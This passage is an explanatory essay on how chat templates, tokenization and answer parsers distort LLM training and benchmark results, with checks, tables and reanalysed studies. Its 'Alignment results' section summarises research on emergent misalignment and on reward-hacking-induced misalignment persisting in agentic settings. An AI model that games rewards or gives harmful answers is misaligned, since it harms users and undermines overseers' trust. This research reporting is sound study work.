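Chat Bricks compares its built-in templates with the official ones whenever someone changes the code. The tests cover combinations of system messages, tools, multiple turns and generation prompts, with each either present or absent. However, the recommended test command skips Llama and Kimi, whose files require permission to download, so anyone using those templates should run their tests separately.

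Requiring a training template to produce the same output as the official one can cause false alarms, because the training template may deliberately keep reasoning that the official one deletes. Prime Intellect marks such intended differences in its tests. It also renders a message with reasoning and tool calls, parses the result, and checks that it matches the original message. This catches errors such as a tool argument that changes from "false" to "False".

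The training library verl checks conversations for inconsistent tokenization during reinforcement learning. In an earlier version of its *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, verl encoded each conversation turn by turn, then again as a whole at the end of the rollout. If the results differed, it logged a warning that began "Inconsistent training and inference tokenization detected." Training continued, so a developer had to notice the warning to catch the mismatch.

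The version from May 2026 runs before the first rollout. verl now replays a few fixed conversations and stops with an error if the tokens between turns don't match the official template. A typical fault is a missing newline after the end marker. The setting `tokenization_sanity_check_mode` has three values:

- `strict`, the default, stops at any difference between turns.
- `ignore_strippable` only warns about differences in spaces and newlines.
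- `disable` turns the check off.

The strict setting is better for most runs because a single newline can matter. The new check finds faults earlier than the old one, but it uses fixed conversations that may not resemble the real data. It also skips custom agent loops that don't declare that they add tool or user messages.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that runs on every real conversation. After each response, the program inserts the sampled text unchanged into the public chat template and requires the result to match the decoded rollout exactly. The check compares strings, so it can't detect when the same text has been split into different tokens, but the system already keeps the sampled token IDs.

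Some tools check templates without loading a model. *Tool-calling compatibility* tested 20 model repositories in August 2026. It could load 18 templates and recorded nine failures of its required checks for tool calls, so published templates should get the same tests as homemade ones. The prefix-preservation test from the section on re-encoding is also fast enough to run at every startup.

### Symptoms and their likely causes

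The same symptom can come from a format fault, another software error or a weak model. The last column gives the quickest way to tell them apart.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward is zero | A rule that no response can satisfy, a template from another model family, or tasks that are too hard | Give the reward function a correct answer written by hand, then read the policy's responses |
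| Scores hardly depend on the question | A missing end marker, a lost question, or a weak reward model | Print the last real token and the decoded input, then run the published example |
| Scores change with batch size | Truncation, a wrong attention mask, broken batching, or rounding | Compare IDs, then score five identical rows |
| Only long responses score badly | Truncation, or worse answers | Compare token counts with the limit and read the last tokens |
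| The policy repeats itself until the limit | Foreign markers, wrong padding, or a collapsed policy | Give the starting model the same token IDs, then the official rendering |
| Training loss looks normal but replies are broken | A shifted loss mask, misaligned image tokens, or old weights on the server | Decode the tokens marked for training, then compare outputs after a weight update |
| The trainer and the server give different log-probabilities | Re-encoded text, old weights, or numerical differences | Compare IDs, then weight versions |
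| Tool use fails after the first call | A wrong role, missing reasoning, or rewritten arguments | Decode the prompt for the second call |
| Learning stalls without an error | Excluded responses, or groups with identical rewards | Count how many responses reach the update |
| A benchmark score is below the published one | A different prompt, length limit, grader or model output | Compare one complete prompt, then count unfinished and unreadable replies |

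In Verma's stalled run, shown in the table, most responses reached the length limit, so the setting `mask_truncated_completions` removed most of the data. The cause was not apparent from the loss. Verma fixed this by raising the limit.

### What a closed interface hides

A closed interface hides the formatted prompt, so a tester can't count the start markers, look at the last token or deliberately remove a marker. Asking the model to repeat its instructions isn't a reliable substitute, because it may refuse or make them up.

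Token counts, if the provider reports them, give some indirect evidence of what input the model received. Nguyen had only these counts for calls on the competition's platform. Prompts rebuilt with the right role and the earlier reasoning matched 181 of 189 counts. Prompts with the wrong role matched one, and prompts without the reasoning matched none. This is good evidence against those two faults, but counts would not reveal a change that keeps the length the same. Without the model's tokenizer, a tester can only check whether adding a message raises the count by a plausible amount.

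A tester can still check behavior by putting an unusual instruction in the system message or a code word in the first turn, then seeing whether the reply follows the instruction or uses the word. This can show that the information arrived, but not that it was in the native format.

Small effects are particularly hard to detect with a closed judge. The two hosted judges that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used return only digits, so even their averaged ratings tied on 27 and 36 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. A formatting error that slightly changed the judge's preference could go undetected in those ties.

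Providers can also change their software without notice. To detect this, a tester can send a fixed set of requests before each evaluation and record the replies, the token counts and the model name that the provider returns. A sudden change in the replies or token counts shows that the provider has changed something, though it could be the model, the template or the sampling settings.

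## Testing whether a reported effect depends on formatting

A reported effect can depend on the format even when every component receives exactly the intended input. Suppose a paper reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on a math benchmark by 22 points, and token checks confirm that the original and trained models received the same correctly rendered prompt. If the original model would do much better with a different prompt, part of the 22 points comes from the trained model having adapted to the one used.

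### Scoring both models in both formats

Researchers can test whether a reported effect depends on formatting by scoring both models on the same items in at least two formats.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 60% |
| Trained model | 62% | 63% |
| Effect of training | 22 points | 3 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(62 − 40) − (63 − 60) = 22 − 3 = 19 points.

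An interaction of zero would mean that training helps equally in both formats, even if one format lowers every score. Here training adds 22 points in format A but only 3 in format B. A paper that tested only one format would report the correct effect for that format but not for the other, and the average of 12.5 points doesn't describe the effect in either.

An interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than a single effect. With 500 items and independent errors, its standard error in the example is about 4.4 points, so the 19-point interaction is clearly distinguishable from zero. The 3-point effect in format B has a standard error of about 3.1 points and could be zero. With only 30 items, the size of the AIME mathematics competition sets, the interaction's standard error is about 18 points, and the same result would be very weak evidence of an interaction. Using the same items in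 all four cells usually reduces the error, because hard items tend to be hard in every cell. To benefit from this, the tester has to compute the interaction for each item before averaging.

The test also needs repeated runs, because scores can change with the random seed alone. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed. Scores on the small competition sets varied by 5 to 15 points, and the researchers recommend at least ten runs for such sets.

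One format should match the one used in training, and another should suit the baseline as well as possible, which for a base model may be plain text. A third format that is new to both models can show whether the trained model learned anything beyond its training format. If the budget allows only one extra measurement, testing the baseline in a second format is usually the most informative. But it can't replace testing both models in every format, because training can also make a model worse outside its training format.

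### Three ways to choose the format for a comparison

Suppose the baseline in the example is a base model whose native format is plain text (B), and training used the chat format (A). Three common rules then give different results.

| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One common format | 22 points in A, 3 in B | How does training change the reply to this exact input? |
| Each model's native format | 62 − 60 = 2 points | Which model does better when people use it as intended? |
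| Best format for each model | 63 − 60 = 3 points | What does training add to what a better prompt could achieve? |

A common format keeps the input constant but may suit only one of the models. Using each model's native format avoids that problem but changes the model and the prompt together, so either could explain a difference in scores. Choosing the best format for each model is the strictest test of a claim that training added a new ability. But picking the highest score can inflate results by chance, especially for a model tried in more formats. The tester should therefore try the same formats on both models, choose the best for each using one set of items, and report scores on another set.

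A paper that publishes all four scores lets its readers apply whichever rule fits their question.

### Two policies and one reward model

The same problem arises when a reward model compares two finished policies. Suppose a developer wrote the scoring program for policy P, so it removes P's end marker but leaves Q's. These average scores are also invented.

| | Program written for P | Corrected program |
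|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Policy Q | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Q's lead | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The interaction of 1.5 reverses the ranking. A shift that affects every response to a prompt equally cancels in training, but this one affects only one of the policies. The program can rescore the stored responses, so the test needs no new ones. One of the two formats is correct here, unlike in a choice between two reasonable benchmark prompts, so the developer should fix the program and use the corrected scores.

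### Measured results for base models

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, measured a full grid of this kind on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They tested two Qwen base models and Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions of them, each with and without the official chat template.

| Model | Format | Base | Instruction-tuned | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
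| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat template | 50.6% | 82.2% | 31.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain text | 72.2% | 83.6% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat template | 40.0% | 72.2% | 32.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain text | 67.6% | 72.8% | 5.2 points |

The interactions are 20.2 and 27.0 points, and almost all of each comes from the base model. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem instead of taking the most likely one, the interaction for the math model was still 19.9 points. The math model's template also contains a system message with an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, so these figures combine the effects of the markers and the instruction.

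*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning, tested base models with Qwen's template, with no template, and with an "R1 template" modeled on DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which describes a conversation and asks for reasoning inside think tags. On five math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9 percent with the R1 template, 24.2 percent with Qwen's and 33.1 percent with none.

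Liu and colleagues then trained the model with each template. Given a suitable set of training questions, every version averaged about 40 percent. The apparent gain was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 without a template. They conclude that an unsuitable template destroys ability that training then rebuilds.

Each trained model was tested only in its own template, so these experiments don't show what the model trained with the R1 template would score on plain text. A conclusion about training data also depended on the template. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score, but with Qwen's template, the easy school problems in GSM8K gave the best score.

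Plain text isn't always the best format for a base model. In the same study, Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with the R1 template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers.

### Corrected baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Most reported lower scores for the untrained model than Qwen's own releases or the standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several cases, the trained model scored below the corrected baseline. The essay lists prompt format, answer parsing, temperature, length limits and missing worked examples as possible causes of the discrepancies.

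The scores that Liu and colleagues measured on MATH-500 show how far the prompt alone can move a baseline.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| No template | 61.8% | 69.0% |

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, from about 49 percent. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent for the same model before this training. If the trained model's score stayed at about 70 percent, the gain would shrink to about 6 points.

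That calculation may be unfair to the original paper, because a better test setup could raise the trained model's score too. The only way to find out is to run the trained model in the better setup, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score.

Format could account for the whole 15-point gap between the baselines. With other settings fixed, removing Qwen's template raised the untrained model's score by 18.4 points in Liu and colleagues' tests and by 21.6 in Wu and colleagues'. The reported 49 percent is also close to the 50.6 that both groups measured with the template. But nobody has changed the settings one at a time to see what moves the score from 49 to 64.3, and the standardized test also used tuned sampling settings and its own answer parser.

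The two groups allowed replies of different lengths, 3,000 and 4,096 tokens. Their scores with the template were identical, and their plain-text scores differed by 3.2 points. This is a rough comparison, but it suggests that other settings affect scores on this benchmark much less than the template does.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single math problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. The abstract of the April 2025 version doesn't break down this gain, but the conference version's abstract adds that only 8.6 points of it go beyond format correction.

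| | Before training | After training | Total gain | Gain beyond format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 73.6% | 37.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Average of six benchmarks | 17.6% | 35.7% | 18.1 points | 7.0 points |

Format correction accounts for 77 percent of the gain on MATH-500 and 61 percent of the average gain. Subtracting the remaining 8.6 points from the final score implies a corrected baseline of 65.0 percent, close to the 61.8 percent that Liu and colleagues measured without a template. In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues also attributed a similarly large share of the gain from full-dataset training to format. The single-example result therefore still holds as a comparison between training on one example and training on the full dataset, but it is much weaker evidence that one example teaches a model to reason.

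### Gains that survived and gains that did not

Correcting the baseline doesn't remove every gain. In standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 percent on MATH-500, while two versions trained with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, scored 76.9 and 79.4 percent. The training helped, but less than instruction tuning, since Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9 percent.

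The results were worse for models built by further training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME problems, the starting model averaged 28.7 percent in the standardized test, and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent. These differences are too small to count as improvements, because the standard deviations across runs were about 5 to 8 points. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, reached 37.0 percent and also improved on other benchmarks.

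The template is a less likely cause here, because the starting model had already learned a chat format. Other settings can easily produce a false gain on so few problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores varied by up to 15 points with temperature, up to 8 with top-p (a setting that excludes unlikely tokens) and up to 8 with the computers used. Changing the evaluation program made no difference to one model's score but lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7 percent. They did not measure how much each cause contributed to the gap for each published result, so the format's share of the Open-RS gap is unknown.

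### A higher baseline can reflect memory

The format with the highest score isn't necessarily the best measure of ability. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem as plain text. The model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen answered 53.6 percent of these unfinished problems correctly, but only 20.2 percent with the chat template on.

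Plain text therefore makes it easier for the model to recall problems from its training data. Part of the template's 21.6-point penalty on complete problems may come from reduced recall rather than reduced mathematical ability. On LiveMathBench, a newer set that Qwen could not complete from memory, Qwen averaged 9.5 percent over 16 samples without the template and 5.8 percent with it. The template still lowered the score, but the scores are too low and the set of 100 problems too small for a precise comparison.

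This complicates the debate about random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, describes three competing explanations for the gains: the training algorithm may strengthen habits the model already has, the benchmark may have leaked into its training data, or strong models may improve for some other reason. The review considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's math models are highly sensitive to the prompt, which shifts the baselines in these studies.

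Wu and colleagues tested the memory explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards steadily improved the model but random rewards did not. Wu and colleagues also observed that the apparent gains on MATH-500 mostly brought the model up to the score it got with plain-text prompts before training. Format and memory could both contribute, so a study should test each of two formats on both an old and a new benchmark.

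### When the answer parser creates the gain

Output format can matter as much as prompt format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on math, using multiple-choice tests from other subjects. A base model might end with "The correct answer is B", while the trained model puts the B in a box. A parser that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong and the trained model right, even though both gave the same answer.

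Lyu read each stored reply twice, once with a parser copied from public code and once with a new parser that accepts a stated answer in either form. If h is the public parser and ω the new one, the format gain is

D = [accuracy(trained, h) − accuracy(base, h)] − [accuracy(trained, ω) − accuracy(base, ω)].

D is the interaction from the crossed design, with parsers in place of prompts. The format share is D divided by the gain measured with the public parser. In the invented example at the start, it is 19/22, or 86 percent.

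Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with the new parser. The format share, meaning the fraction of the gain that disappeared under the new parser, was therefore 82 percent. It was 77 percent when language models read a sample of the replies instead, without being told which model had written each one. The base models boxed 27 percent of their readable answers, and the trained models boxed 58 percent.

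Results varied widely between parsers. On one science test, Qwen2.5-7B's measured gain was 30.6 points with two parsers that read only boxed answers, 9.8 with the new parser, and 1.0 with a public parser that also reads letters in the text. With a parser that looks for a line beginning "Answer:", the score fell by 1.8 points. Even the new parser's figure was too high here, because it missed base-model answers written as a complete option on a separate line.

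The format share also depends on the prompt and the model. For one pair on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share was 88 percent with a prompt that asked for a box and 31 percent with a pilot prompt that replaced the default system message. For a 32-billion-parameter pair from another project, it was 2.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −18.5 to 19.9. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer on request. The 82 percent is therefore not a general estimate for reinforcement learning. Lyu also generated the replies with new prompts, so its results don't measure how much of any published gain came from format.

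### A finding about similar ideas that reversed

Formatting can change the direction of a result as well as its size. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different language models produce similar ideas in response to open-ended requests. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) repeated one of its tests with and without chat templates, asking 14 models to write a metaphor about time and collecting 50 replies from each.

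With the templates, most replies described time as a river or a weaver. Kwon and Zou describe the opposite trend without them. The models wrote about mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows, and the replies were much more spread out when plotted by meaning.

The evidence for the reversal is only one request and a plot, with no numerical measure of diversity. Removing the template also changes the task, because a chat model may continue the text instead of answering it. In the paper's main experiment, which used neutral opening phrases without templates, 6.8 percent of outputs fell into long repetition. For a fair comparison, researchers should check that replies in both formats are usable metaphors before measuring their diversity.

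People normally use these models through a chat template, so the original finding still describes the ideas that users receive. The reversal suggests that the similarity comes from how the models behave in chat, not from a limit on what they can write. Someone who wants more varied ideas could therefore change the format before looking for a different model.

Rankings can also change with the wording around a question. In *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared ways of generating text with diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens in any order. Some methods save time by filling in several tokens at once. One of these, Fast-dLLM, scored 3.8 points below the standard method on MATH-500 with one prompt and 1.2 points above it with another.

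Either difference could be noise, but the rankings were unstable overall. For two models, the average Kendall's tau between rankings from different prompts was 0.539 and 0.477, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, this means two prompts put a given pair of methods in the same order about three quarters of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing with several prompts, and ranking closely matched methods probably requires more than two.

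### Alignment results

Safety studies can use the same grid, measuring the rate of harmful answers instead of accuracy. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and did so more often when asked to answer in a code-like format that resembled the training data.

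Testing only ordinary questions would underestimate how far the behavior had spread, while testing only the code-like format could overestimate how often most users would see it. The original model also needs to be tested with both formats, because an unusual format might increase harmful answers even without training.

Later work found a similar dependence on context. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests, but some misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. The chat and agent tests differ in task as well as format, so they don't isolate the effect of the template.

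Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model less safe. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on tasks such as school math and varied the prompt templates used in training and testing. Models kept more of their original safety behavior when they were fine-tuned without a safety prompt and tested with one than when the same prompt was used throughout. A single test after fine-tuning could therefore make the same training data look either fairly safe or harmful, depending on the templates.

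For safety, all three rules for choosing a format may be inadequate. An attacker can try many formats and use whichever works, so the highest rate of harmful answers across formats matters most for deliberate misuse. For accidental harm, the rate in the format people normally use is more relevant.

### Is learning a format a real gain?

The 22-point effect in the invented example is real for someone who uses format A, who gets correct answers 62 percent of the time instead of 40. The trained model is also less sensitive to the prompt. The lower of its two scores is 62 percent, compared with 40 for the baseline. This is valuable in a product whose users write requests in many ways.

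The gain matters less if the user could have changed the format instead. A researcher with a math benchmark can easily switch to format B and get 60 percent from the untrained model. But an assistant that holds long conversations needs turn markers, and an agent has to write tool calls that its software can parse. Plain text may not be an option for these uses, in which case the model has to learn the format.

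Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, provide evidence that this learning can be useful but narrow. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to complete simulated web tasks, then changed how the program presented each page. The change did not affect the information, available actions or rewards, so the best decisions stayed the same.

| Presentation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
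| As in training | 85.0% |
| Actions shown as a list | 86.0% |
| Codes for the actions reassigned (three versions) | 57.1% to 68.2% |
| Order of the fields reversed | 19.2% |

The model had become good at the tasks, but much of its skill depended on the familiar format. A user who reorders the fields loses most of the benefit.

Mu and colleagues also found that testing an existing model in a new format can be misleading. When they added an action that performs two clicks at once, the trained model did worse. After further training with the new action, it did better than a model that had received the same amount of extra training with the old actions. The crossed design measures how well existing models work in each format, but it can't show which format would be best after more training.

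The objection therefore shows that format gains can have value, but it doesn't support a claim that training improved reasoning in general. Better reasoning should help in every format the baseline can already use well, so in the invented example only 3 points can be attributed to it. A paper can accurately claim 22 points in format A as long as it also reports format B and doesn't attribute the whole gain to better reasoning.

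### What a paper should publish

Readers can check most of this themselves if a paper publishes the right files.

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| One complete rendered prompt for each model and format, with special tokens and newlines visible | Markers, wording, worked examples and the start of the reply |
| The token IDs of those prompts | Doubled or missing markers and unexpected token splits |
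| The chat template, and the exact versions of the tokenizer and software | Whether an update has changed the input |
| The system prompt, including any default text or date | Whether both models received the same instructions |
| Temperature, top-p, stop strings, length limit, number of runs and hardware | Whether something other than format explains a difference |
| The answer parser, and the share of each model's replies that it could read | Whether it missed more of one model's answers |
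| Every raw reply, with its question and score | Whether another parser gives the same result |
| The score of each model in each format | Whether the effect depends on the format |

The entry for the system prompt should distinguish between no system turn, an empty one and the template's default. A software version number may not be enough, because someone can change a template without renaming it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies the exact file. Lyu recorded one for each of 264 files of replies. Each reply also includes the hash of the question file, so readers can confirm that both models answered the same questions.

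Raw replies are especially useful because anyone can rescore them without running the models. Lyu's analysis of stored replies needed only a laptop. But replies don't show what the model received, so the rendered prompts are needed too. Hochlehnert and colleagues published their code, prompts and outputs, along with a container that reproduces the software environment.

Some of these files may be impossible to release. If the benchmark questions are confidential, the paper can include the rendered prompt and token IDs for an invented question. For a hosted model, the paper can include the original messages instead of the rendered prompt, along with the settings, the dates, and the model name and token counts that the provider returned.
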